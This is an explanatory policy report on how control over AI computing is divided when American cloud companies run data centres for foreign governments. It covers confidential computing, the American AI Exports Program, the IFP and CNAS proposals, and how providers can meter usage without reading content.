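# Who controls AI computing that an American cloud company runs for a foreign government

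## What a cloud company does when it runs AI computing for a government

In cloud computing, a company buys, houses and maintains computers, and customers pay for the processing and storage they use over a network. Three American firms, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure services, according to Duffy's *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*. So a government that wants large amounts of AI computing often uses machines that an American company owns or manages, sometimes in the government's own country.

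These arrangements involve three main roles. The provider is the American company that supplies the cloud service or the platform it runs on. The customer government is the foreign state, ministry or military whose work runs on the machines. The operator runs the data centre day to day, and may be the provider, a local company or the customer government.

Suppose a health ministry rents 1,000 AI chips from an American provider to train and run a model that reads hospital records. The chips are in a building the ministry owns in the country's capital, and the provider's staff install and run them. AWS has offered nearly the same arrangement since December 2025 under the name AI Factories. The customer supplies the space and power, and AWS deploys and manages everything inside (AWS, 2025). The ministry would be a small customer compared with a Saudi site that Amazon says is designed for up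 to 150,000 chips.

### The layers, from the building up

The bottom layer is the building, electricity and cooling, and its limits constrain every layer above it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, which racks of AI chips now commonly exceed, so a site without liquid cooling or a large enough grid connection cannot use chips it already has. In the example, the ministry controls this layer. It can stop everything within seconds by cutting the power, but control of this layer does not let it keep the service running without the provider.

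In an ordinary cloud contract, the provider maintains the chips and their firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. The provider also replaces failed parts, installs security patches and destroys old drives. This work is sensitive because firmware runs beneath the machine's other software, so a bad update can undermine the protections above it.

Host software runs on top of the hardware. Its main component is usually a hypervisor, a program that divides a physical server into several virtual ones, keeps each customer's code and data apart, and separates customers from the provider. A customer can instead rent "bare metal", a server without the provider's hypervisor, and manage all the software itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that the provider still controls the network in that case. With a conventional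 hypervisor, an administrator with enough rights could in principle look into a customer's memory. One safeguard is confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps the work encrypted or isolated from the operator during processing. AWS has its own safeguard, and states that its staff have no way to log in to the servers that run customers' virtual machines or to read their memory. This is AWS's own account of its design, and it doesn't address whether AWS can switch the service off.

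The control plane is the management software used to allocate, configure, meter and shut off machines. It is the least visible layer and probably the most important one here, partly because it can run outside the building that houses the machines. Customers reach an AI Factory through the console of a "parent Region" (a Region is AWS's term for a cluster of its data centres). Training and query answering stay on the customer's site unless the customer chooses to connect them to services in the Region. But if a country has no Region of its own, the records could stay in the capital while the commands that allocate machines pass through a system abroad.

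The ministry's own models and data are the top layer. The ministry decides which staff get accounts, what each account may do and who holds the encryption keys. Providers generally leave security at this layer to the customer, so a careless ministry can leak hospital records even if the provider runs the data centre well.

### Provisioning, scaling and monitoring

Provisioning means allocating machines to a customer and setting them up for use. If the ministry's engineers ask for 200 of the 1,000 chips, the control plane checks that their account has permission, finds free servers, loads the system software, attaches storage and a private network, hands over access and starts billing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) defines a cloud partly by the ability to do this quickly and with very little involvement from the provider. In practice, no employee needs to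 approve the request. The provider exercises its authority through the software that grants requests and through its ability to change that software's settings.

Scaling means raising or lowering the amount of computing a customer can use. A ministry with a dedicated site of 1,000 chips can use as many of them as it likes, but going beyond 1,000 requires more hardware, so the cloud's usual promise of more capacity on demand no longer holds. AWS plans the expansion of an AI Factory jointly with the customer, adds newer generations of chips through an addendum to a private pricing agreement, and estimates that a first deployment takes three to six months once the building is ready. A provider can therefore keep a government at its present size by not signing the addendum, even if it never interferes with the running service.

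Monitoring means collecting information about who uses the machines, how much they use them and, in some forms, what they do with them. The most important distinction is between content and usage data. Content is the customer's data, code, models, prompts and outputs. In this example, it includes the hospital records and the model that reads them. Usage data covers the other records about a workload, such as chip-hours, storage volume, network traffic and power draw. If the ministry keeps all its chips busy for a 30-day month, the meter shows 720,000 chip-hours but no information about patients.

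Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read several providers' privacy policies to find out what information such companies hold. The companies already collect customer details, billing records and measurements of whole clusters, such as power consumption and traffic between servers. Some also record how hard each chip is working. Providers typically cannot inspect or keep customers' code and data, by design. Detailed measurements of a chip can reveal something about the data passing through it, but the two kinds of information are still distinct enough for a contract to treat them separately.

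A provider that operates the machines has to do some monitoring, because it needs usage data to bill the customer, find failing servers and detect intruders. A government can therefore hardly expect an American company to run its data centre and know nothing about how the machines are used. It can negotiate how detailed the records are, how long the company keeps them and who else may see them.

The table sets out what each task requires and the power that comes with it.

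| Task | Access it requires | Power it gives whoever performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the building, power and cooling | Physical control of the site and its grid connection | Can stop everything at once and limits growth, but cannot read content or continue the service alone |
| Installing chips and updating firmware | Entry to the server halls and the right to load low-level software | Can withhold parts and patches; a malicious update could weaken the protections above it |
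| Maintaining host software | Administrator rights on the servers, or the right to push updates to them | Determines how well the machine isolates content, and in a conventional design could open a way to read it |
| Provisioning | Control-plane rights and knowledge of whose account is asking | Can grant, refuse or revoke the use of machines |
| Scaling | Control-plane rights up to the installed capacity; a supply of chips beyond it | Can cap or shrink the customer's computing |
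| Monitoring usage | Meters, power and network readings, and sometimes chip-level counters | Knows how much the customer computes and when, which can justify a bill, a limit or a report to a regulator |
| Running the models and data | The customer's accounts and encryption keys | Reads content and decides what the machines are for |

In the example the provider performs five of these tasks. The ministry has the building and its own models and data.

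Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's whole account as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. They judged in 2024 that a provider could not block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. So a provider that honours the ministry's privacy can cut off the ministry or give it fewer machines, but it can't turn off only the model it objects to. The ministry can copy its models and take them elsewhere, but it can't copy the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case for governing AI through hardware on this difference, since machines are hard to share and easy to withhold, unlike data, algorithms and trained models.

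### Why the address does not settle control

Both the ministry's government and the United States can claim authority over the machines that hold the hospital records, because the data centre is in the ministry's capital and its operator is an American company. Under the territorial principle of jurisdiction, a state may claim authority over conduct within its borders, or with substantial effects there. The ministry's government can also enforce its claim directly, since its police can enter the building and its courts can punish the people who work there. International law also recognises a nationality principle, under which a state may claim authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Some American law already relies on the company's nationality, including the disclosure law that can require American providers to hand over data they hold abroad.

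Jurisdiction alone does not give either government control, which also depends on how it can enforce an order, whether the company cooperates and what agreements exist between the two states. Cruzes draws a related distinction between legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. The ministry has plenty of legal authority over its building. Operationally, it controls the power switch and its own accounts.

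Most counts of AI infrastructure go by location. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes one such census, which found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) counted by the operator's nationality instead. They searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, used ordinary searches and industry databases where it returned nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, in data running to the third quarter of 2024. The capacity of most sites is not public, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in.

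| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but they run the big ones. The main reason for caution is that a large share of the investment is in projects with no identified operator. The American share of investment would be 84% if American companies turned out to run all of those projects, and would stay at 48% if they ran none, though neither extreme is likely. Some of those projects are planned sites that had not yet announced an operator. Chinese projects are almost certainly undercounted, since little about them is public.

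A second problem with the 48% figure is that it combines companies working at different layers. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran a data centre's operations or provided cloud services in it. Their starting list of American operators therefore included Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power, alongside AWS and Microsoft. Both kinds of company are equally subject to American law, but only the cloud company has the control plane. The 48% is therefore best read as a rough measure of how much foreign computing Washington could try to reach through an American company, not how much an American company could read or shut down.

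The same caution applies to the study's figure of about 76% for the share of the world's large-scale data centre capacity under American jurisdiction. The study takes an industry estimate that 54% of this capacity is in the United States and adds 48% of the remainder. But the 48% is a share of money, some of it not yet spent, rather than a share of capacity.

### What governments mean by sovereignty

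Governments usually say they want sovereignty from these arrangements, but they mean quite different things by it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) sorts official uses of the word into four senses from political theory, including a state's control over what crosses its borders and its effective authority within them. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes data sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction over records, from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who has access to it. When judging a contract, it is more useful to ask what the government fears. These fears fall into about five groups.

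France's main concern is legal authority. Its strictest security standard for cloud services, SecNumCloud, is meant to keep data under European law. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that two French-controlled ventures built to meet the standard, S3NS and Bleu, run on Google's and Microsoft's technology respectively. This approach allows American software as long as the operator is not American.

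Britain's intelligence agencies put secrecy first and evidently care less about their cloud supplier's nationality. Meinhardt and colleagues list the infrastructure that AWS supplies to the agencies among air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks.

The Dutch parliament passed eight motions in March 2025 to reduce the country's reliance on American technology companies, including one calling for a Dutch cloud platform. Duffy connects moves like this to a fear that Washington might abruptly order American providers to cut off service to a country. There is a precedent in Russia, where the large American providers stopped taking new customers in 2022 and the US Treasury made them drop their remaining customers in June 2024. Preventing a provider from reading a government's data does not address this fear if the provider can still shut off the service.

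Singapore looks more like a case of bargaining power. Google Cloud and China's Alibaba Cloud both operate there, and the government treats its ties to American and Chinese suppliers as a strength, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET classifies Singapore's motive as soft power, but a customer with two rival suppliers can turn to the other if one raises its price or changes its terms. Iceland instead traded domestic data for access to OpenAI's models, in a partnership to preserve the Icelandic language.

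China wants full independence, or as close to it as it can get. Duffy notes that it had spent more than $150 billion on semiconductor self-sufficiency by 2024 without achieving it. Few other countries could try. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information about the chips. The health ministry's contract does not meet the standard of full independence, regardless of its privacy clause.

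Since one word covers all of these aims, a provider can truthfully advertise a "sovereign" service that does nothing for the customer's actual worry. Four control questions are harder to blur:

1. Who can read the content?
2. Who can see the usage data?
3. Who can limit or stop the service?
4. Whose law binds the operator?

A government that cares most about secrecy should start with the questions about content and usage data, since even the hours when an intelligence agency's machines are busy may be worth hiding. Continuity depends on who can stop the service, and legal authority depends on whose law binds the operator. Bargaining power depends on all of these factors and on whether another supplier is available, which lies outside the contract.

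On terms like those AWS publishes, control would be split between the ministry and the provider. Only the ministry can read the hospital records, if the hardware works as the company describes. Both can see the usage data. The ministry can stop the service by switching off the power, and the provider can stop it from the control plane, but only the provider can start it again. The operator has to obey two governments, which may give it conflicting orders.

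## A proposal to keep operation American and hide the work from the operator

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy research group, wants the US government to promote roughly this division of control abroad. American companies would continue to control provisioning, scaling and monitoring. The partner government would get a data centre on its own soil, and confidential computing would stop the company from reading what runs there. IFP calls this a workable compromise, but whether it is one depends mostly on which risks worry the partner.

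The proposal dates from December 2025, when the Department of Commerce was asking for advice on the American AI Exports Program. President Trump created the program in July 2025, through Executive Order 14320, to get American AI adopted abroad ahead of China's. It promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. Companies with an approved package get help from American diplomats, faster handling of export licences and referrals to federal lenders.

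The order did not define "deployment" of American AI. A company might qualify by selling chips to a foreign buyer, or by keeping the chips and selling computing as a service. IFP urged Commerce to count American-operated cloud services, and ideally to favour them in countries that are not close allies.

### Four reasons to sell a service instead of chips

IFP's first argument is speed. A new data centre can take years to build, while a cloud company can often serve a foreign customer from one it already has. This works best for customers willing to send their work abroad. Most countries have no public cloud AI computing of their own, so they can either use a foreign data centre soon or wait for a local one, which would reassure them more. IFP suggests that confidential computing can ease worries about data held abroad. It may satisfy a government worried about snooping, but it can't satisfy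 a law that requires records to stay in the country, because encrypting records doesn't change where they are.

The next argument is scale. The large American providers already have the experience and equipment to serve most regions, and they can start a customer on machines abroad and build locally once demand appears. A government that rents only what it needs avoids committing to a data centre it can't fill. In May 2024, for example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, with the Kenyan government as an intended customer. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly for lack of demand.

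IFP also values what it calls "stickiness". A chip sale brings in money once, while a cloud customer keeps paying and often buys software and applications from the same company. The provider's commercial success therefore comes with the customer's "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". Stickiness also makes it harder for Chinese companies to compete. If a government owns American chips, a Chinese firm can offer to run its own platform and applications on them, but if the government rents an American cloud, the firm has to match the hardware, platform and applications all at once.

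The remaining reason is security. Because an American provider keeps control of the machines, it can verify who its customers are, keep basic records of how much computing they use, and revoke their access. A company that sells chips loses track of them once they leave the country. However, cloud services also let a Chinese company remotely rent chips that it is barred from buying. No American rule dealt with this when IFP wrote. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now restricts chip exports to data centres that supply such customers on a large scale. It also exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions from new licence requirements in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

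A customer might want speed and scale, but stickiness and security mainly benefit the United States. Much of the security benefit is the power to cut a customer off. If a partner negotiated the removal of that power, Washington would lose one of its main reasons for preferring a cloud service to a chip sale.

IFP thinks the United States can set terms because partners have few alternatives. Estimates of China's AI chip output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000, well below China's own needs. American vendors produced about 4.8 million data centre AI chips in 2023. IFP extrapolates to near 11 million for 2025 by assuming that shipments grew 50% a year, the rate that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, forecasts for its AI chip business. Even if that estimate is far off, American output would still be much larger than China's.

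Federal money gives Commerce much less leverage. The two likely lenders together have about $305 billion in authorised funding, which has to cover six years and all their other projects. The largest American cloud companies expect to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. So the program can slightly influence the companies' choices, but the terms a foreign government gets will depend mostly on the company it negotiates with.

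### What the program requires of an operator

Commerce opened its first call for packages in April 2026, on looser terms than IFP had proposed. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer standing packages, which American officials would present to foreign buyers as a menu. Each applicant had to explain which companies would build, own, operate and support its package, including any cloud or managed-service arrangement, but Commerce did not say who should fill those roles.

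It was much more specific about nationality elsewhere in the package.

| Part of the package | What Commerce requires |
|---|---|
| Lead company | Organised and based in the United States, with no foreign parent |
| Hardware, including cloud services | Presumed acceptable if at least 51% of the value is American |
| AI models | Owner at least 51% American-owned and controlled; for open-weight models, an American company may qualify by providing deployment and support |
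| Members, subcontractors and local partners | None based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern" |
| Operator | The applicant must identify it; no general requirement that it be American |

An American company could therefore run the data centre itself, or supply the platform and leave the daily work to a local telecoms firm. Applicants did not generally have to name local firms that only help with deployment or maintenance. The rules still somewhat favour American operation. Cloud services count as part of the hardware layer, and a foreign company can supply the largest share of that layer by value only as an exception, in a package for its own country. Commerce calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise.

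The application requirements did not single out confidential computing. Applicants had to describe their privacy and security measures and the American or comparable cybersecurity standards those measures would meet. A consortium could in principle have described only access rules, audits and intrusion detection, which are useful against outsiders but don't stop the operator's own administrators from reading a customer's data.

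Some of Commerce's decisions matched what IFP wanted. IFP had argued that large American companies should be able to apply without partners. Commerce's International Trade Administration set no minimum number of members and let one member cover several layers. It also let buyers take only part of a package.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November Commerce designated the first 33 consortia. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 different lead companies among them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The administration had by then adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI, so the program is now called the American SI Exports Program.

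One of the packages comes from Salesforce, a business software company. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), Salesforce would use its own and other companies' models to supply AI agents through its cloud architecture, which runs on American infrastructure. This is clearly the kind of service IFP favours. A ministry that bought it would own no chips and might depend on several American companies, one for the applications, perhaps another for the models and a third for the machines that run them.

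Designation does little to determine who controls the computing. It brings government support but no export contract, so each buyer still has to negotiate the division of work. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support on single deals, offering only the layers each deal needs. A plain sale of servers could apparently qualify, though IFP hoped to steer customers away from that kind of export.

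### How confidential computing shuts the operator out

Ordinary encryption protects records in storage and while they travel over a network, but a conventional server has to decrypt them to compute on them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that computation too.

Take the health ministry with 1,000 chips. It wants to fine-tune a model on patient records, which means giving an existing model some further training on new examples. The job needs 200 chips for ten days. The process would go roughly like this:

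1. As the server starts, the hardware records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads. If anyone has altered the software, the fingerprint comes out different.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprints and evidence of its own identity. This signed report is the attestation.
3. The ministry checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved.
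4. If everything matches, the ministry releases the key to its encrypted records into the protected part of the machine. If something doesn't match, it keeps the key, and the provider is left holding data it can't read.
5. The machine decrypts the records and trains the model inside protected memory, both on the main processor (the CPU) and on the AI chips (the GPUs). The provider's administrators and its hypervisor can't read that memory.
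6. When the job ends, the machine encrypts the finished model for the ministry and deletes the working copies and the key.

The order of the steps makes this useful, because the ministry hands over nothing readable until it has evidence about the machine, and it makes the decision itself at the fourth step. If the ministry skips the check or approves any report it receives, it is again relying on the provider's word.

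If the protection works, knowledge of the job divides as follows.

| The provider can see | The provider cannot see |
|---|---|
| Whose account ordered the job, and which 200 chips it got | The patient records |
| When the job started, stopped or failed | The examples and instructions used in training |
| Total use, here 48,000 chip-hours | The fine-tuned model |
| The size of the encrypted files and the volume of network traffic | Questions that doctors later put to the model, and its answers |
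| Power draw | The key that unlocks any of these |

The provider still has what it needs to run the site. It may also be able to guess at the kind of work, since training a model and answering queries can leave different patterns in the usage data. The proposal still improves on a conventional server, where everything in the right-hand column depends on the provider's good behaviour.

The same protection can also hide a company's model from the customer. IFP suggests using it for testing, so that a partner government could run its own evaluations of a closed American model on local machines without getting access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The ministry should consider this before it fine-tunes anything. It can take a fine-tuned open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to another supplier, but if it starts from a closed model, it may put a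 great deal of work into something it can use only where the owner allows.

### What the protection leaves unsettled

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) that confidential computing costs more than ordinary cloud service and that some markets can't afford the difference. It suggests that the export program help pay for sensitive work in fields such as health, finance and defence, and reward applicants who specify which workloads need the protection. That seems sensible, since a ministry has little reason to pay extra to protect information that is already public, such as a vaccination timetable.

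Confidential computing appears to be fairly widely available. CNAS reports that by April 2026 at least two American providers offered it in data centres across Brazil, India, South Africa and other countries. For AI work, a buyer also has to check whether the local service protects the AI chips as well as the ordinary processors, because protecting the processors does little for a model that trains on unprotected chips.

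A harder problem is that IFP's design gives the operator constant physical access to the machines while trying to keep it out of the data. A technician who can open the server and attach equipment to it is much more difficult to shut out than an administrator who types commands from another city, and a ministry should get the chip maker to state in writing whether its guarantees cover both. A local data centre helps because the ministry can decide who enters the server hall, have its own staff watch the work, and inspect a machine before releasing any keys to it.

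For the attestation to prove anything, the ministry also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip's maker is the obvious party to vouch for that, but it is probably American too. The ministry would then be reducing its trust in one American company by trusting another that is subject to the same country's law.

Somebody also has to check the reports. If the ministry leaves this to a service run by its provider, the provider is vouching for its own machines. A ministry with enough skilled staff should do the checking itself, and one without them could hire a firm with no stake in the contract. Whoever does it, the check would fail if the chip maker withdrew its endorsement of a chip, and the ministry would then have to withhold the key under its own procedure. A check meant to protect secrecy can therefore give another company, the chip maker, a way to interrupt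 the work.

Confidential computing does not prevent the provider from cutting off a customer's access. The provider can cancel access to the 200 chips on the sixth day without having read any of the ministry's records, and the ministry loses any unsaved progress. IFP sees this as part of the technology's appeal, because partners get privacy while American companies keep control over the computing capacity.

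Governments have a recent reason to take this seriously. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said it would disable two of them for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Anthropic had restored access by early July, after the government lifted the controls (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Encryption on the customer's side would not have kept the models running.

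Some of the usage data might also go beyond the provider. IFP wants operators to report to Commerce how busy their data centres are, to help judge whether the program works. The reports would not disclose customers' information, and might be made only once a year, in bands of ten percentage points. Such a figure would reveal almost nothing about any one customer of a data centre that has hundreds, but at a site built for a single ministry it would show how heavily that ministry uses the site. An intelligence agency would probably object even to an annual report in bands that broad.

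IFP's suggested safeguards for large packages are even harder to reconcile with confidential computing. The companies would certify that the hardware serves only approved commercial purposes and isn't diverted to uses, such as military or surveillance work, that would harm American security interests. American export officials would have the right to audit the site. But it's hard to see how a company could certify the purpose of work it can't read. It can check who the customer is, get a written promise and look for anything odd in the usage data. That may be adequate for a hospital system. But an interior ministry could use the same records and chips for a clinic or a police database, so the company would mostly be certifying what the customer had told it.

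### CNAS's four commitments

CNAS published its alternative in the same month that Commerce opened applications. CNAS begins by complaining that Washington is trying to define sovereignty for everybody else. The administration had argued that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology". A customer of an American-operated cloud would use the technology but own none of it. Other governments define sovereignty differently. Honduras has spoken of national ownership of its platform, a British minister has spoken of "strategic leverage", and delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that aimed at "complete independence" from foreign platforms.

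The export program won't satisfy all of these. CNAS proposes a minimum offer based on security, resilience, openness and partnership. It overlaps with IFP's proposal on security but differs on most of the rest.

CNAS uses "security" mainly to mean data protection, and it too recommends confidential computing. It describes governments as caught between Chinese hacking and the fear that Americans could access their data or that American companies have built in "kill switches". It thinks these fears about America may be overblown, but wants technical remedies for them because assurances from Washington won't persuade anyone. Confidential computing helps protect data from American access but doesn't prevent the use of a kill switch.

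The two groups disagree about resilience. IFP offers local data centres as reassurance, while CNAS warns that governments can overdo them. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre belonging to the French company OVH, and thousands of customers lost their data because the site had no off-site backup. Iranian strikes on AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates later showed that war poses a similar risk. CNAS therefore wants American officials to describe sovereignty as "continuity under crisis" instead of control over a location.

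Copies in three countries protect against fires and missiles because they survive the loss of one building. They offer less protection against the provider, because if the same company runs all three, a single decision or order can stop them together. The copies also become subject to the laws of the countries that host them. A ministry that wants protection against both physical damage and a shutdown needs a backup run by someone other than the provider, and it would be odd for an American export program to sell one.

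Open models would give a government more protection against the kill switch. CNAS wants the program to include American open-weight models, which a government can download, inspect, adapt and keep running without access to American servers. The provider can't recall a copy that the ministry already has. If the ministry had fine-tuned such a model and then lost its 1,000 chips, it could still run the model on a few servers of its own to answer doctors' questions, but more slowly and for fewer hospitals. It couldn't train a large successor until it found more chips. CNAS accepts that open models may lag behind the best closed ones and are harder to safeguard against misuse, so it would promote only models that have passed tests for dangerous capabilities.

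Partnership means giving local companies part of the work. In Honduras, for example, the Californian company MeetKai worked through Hondutel, the state telecoms company, and gained access to the government that it could hardly have built alone. CNAS wants Commerce to favour applicants for financial support who have credible local partners.

How much control this transfers depends on the partner's tasks. A local firm that sells subscriptions and trains users has no more power over the machines than the ministry did before, but a firm that has administrator rights on the control plane and can restart the service without calling the United States has a great deal. CNAS describes the local firms as service and deployment partners within an American-led stack, which sounds closer to the first arrangement. That arrangement would create local jobs and probably some goodwill, but it wouldn't change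 who can shut the service off.

### The trouble with stickiness

The strongest objection to IFP's plan is that one of its selling points in Washington, dependence on America, is what many partners want to avoid. "Most countries want American technology, but not American dependency," IFP acknowledges. Yet it lists dependence among the advantages of the cloud, and it would have Commerce track average contract length and renewal rates partly to see whether customers stay.

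Official statements contain the same contradiction. CyberScoop quotes the executive order's aim to "secure our continued technological dominance". When the Department of Commerce (2026) launched the call for proposals, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised the world a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" and, in the next sentence, said the program would cement America's position as the "indispensable engine" of secure AI.

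IFP's answer is largely about presentation. It advises American officials to stop talking abroad about dominance and let companies show how they can improve hospitals, banks or farms. CNAS agrees that the language does damage. But the fear also comes from the contracts, since a minister can read one and see who is able to end it.

There is still a fair case for stickiness. A high renewal rate may just mean that customers like the service. A provider with years of future revenue at stake also has a reason to treat its customer well that a company already paid for its chips lacks. And a government that buys chips outright will still depend on the same few companies for firmware updates, spare parts and newer chips.

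How far this goes depends on how hard it is to leave. Singapore can bargain because its provider knows the country could switch to a competitor. A poorer country with a single local data centre, staff trained on one company's tools and a fine-tuned model it can't move elsewhere has much less bargaining power. IFP wants the program to concentrate on what it calls "swing states", such as Brazil and Indonesia, which hedge between Washington and Beijing. These governments are the most likely to see the difficulty of switching as a drawback. IFP expects that some may buy American products but keep them out of critical operations, for fear that Washington will one day use them as a weapon. If that happens, the program will have sold a lot of computing without gaining Washington much influence.

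A ministry that wants the speed of the cloud can ask for terms that make leaving easier. It could negotiate a long notice period before any commercial suspension, an option to buy the machines, and the right to run its fine-tuned model elsewhere. An American company can agree to all of these, although a notice period won't help much if the US government orders the company to stop. Each concession also weakens either the lock-in or the power to revoke access that made IFP prefer the cloud.

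## What a provider can learn without reading the work

A provider that can't read a ministry's records can still learn a good deal from usage data. The levels of monitoring, from lowest to highest, are the customer's identity, chip-hours, total computation, the type of workload and the content of the work. Confidential computing reliably blocks only the monitoring of content.

The idea of using cloud companies for oversight in this way developed in 2023 and 2024. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed borrowing the know-your-customer check from banking, where a bank has to verify who a client is and who owns it. The US government would require cloud companies to do the same whenever a customer's computing passed a high threshold. The following year, Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers, as "record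 keepers" that retain usage data and "verifiers" that check customers' claims against it. Both proposals mainly target companies that develop advanced AI models, and they fit a foreign government less well because it has its own secrets and laws.

| Rung | Data the provider needs | What the data reveals | Does confidential computing block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Registration papers, owners, payment details, login addresses | Who is responsible for the account | No |
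| Chip-hours | Billing and allocation records | The scale and timing of the work | No |
| Total computation | Chip-hours, the chip's peak speed, and a measured or assumed utilisation | An upper limit on the size of any one job | No, though it may hide some chip readings that would sharpen the estimate |
| Type of workload | Power draw, network traffic, chip counters | Probably whether the chips are training a model | Partly; a power meter outside the server still works |
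| Content | Code, data, models, prompts and outputs | What the work is for | Yes, unless the customer chooses to prove something about it |

### Identity and chip-hours

The identity check that Egan and Heim propose covers a company's registration, its directors, and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or has substantial control over it. A health ministry would pass most of this check easily because its ownership is already known. The provider would have more trouble learning who will use the chips. A national procurement office might buy capacity for the whole government and pass some of it to the police or the army, and the provider would see only one account. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, check whether the customer rents it to others, but they accept that a stated purpose is difficult to verify.

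From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. A cloud company likewise has little commercial reason to press a large government customer for details unless somebody checks whether it does.

Chip-hours are more reliable than the purpose a customer states, because they come from the provider's own billing system. Heim and colleagues consider them very hard or impossible for a customer to alter.

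### From chip-hours to total computation

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for turning such records into an amount of work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula, which in this report's terms is:

computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An operation is a single calculation, usually a multiplication or an addition. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work actually achieves. Suppose the ministry's 1,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and they run for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the sum is:

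10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The ministry would need all of its chips for more than nine months to perform that many. It would need about eight years to reach 10^26, the reporting threshold in an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

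The provider can therefore say with some confidence that the ministry's computing that month did not reach the European threshold. Even at an impossible 100% utilisation, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Compute accounting is probably most useful for ruling things out in this way, which requires no access to the ministry's code or data.

A provider can learn much less from the total about what the ministry did. The same total could come from one large training run, hundreds of small experiments, or a month of answering doctors' questions. The 40% utilisation figure is also often a guess. If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest applying a standard assumption to the billed hours or inferring it from power consumption. But power consumption isn't strictly proportional to the work done, and raising the assumed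 utilisation from 20% to 60% triples the estimate. The peak speed is uncertain too, because AI chips calculate faster with less precise numbers and the provider may not know what precision a job uses. And a provider counts only its own machines, so if a government uses two suppliers, each could see only half of its computing.

Total computation is also a weak guide to what a customer's AI can do. The ministry can download a strong open-weight model that somebody else trained, and that training would not appear in its account. It can also get more from a small model by letting it compute for longer on each answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a model with about four billion parameters that performed on par with larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, when researchers gave it extra computation this way.

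A more trustworthy count might one day come from the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could report the amount of computation without exposing the rest of the work, but lists leaks of sensitive information among the unsolved problems. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed these for debugging, and Ansari judges them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips would have them.

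### Telling training from other work

The next method uses patterns in power use to distinguish training a large model from answering queries. During training, the chips calculate together at high power, pause to exchange results, and start again, about once a second. Answering queries has no such shared rhythm, because separate batches of questions don't need to stay in step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes a report from the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, that power consumption across the data centre fluctuated by tens of megawatts in an instant.

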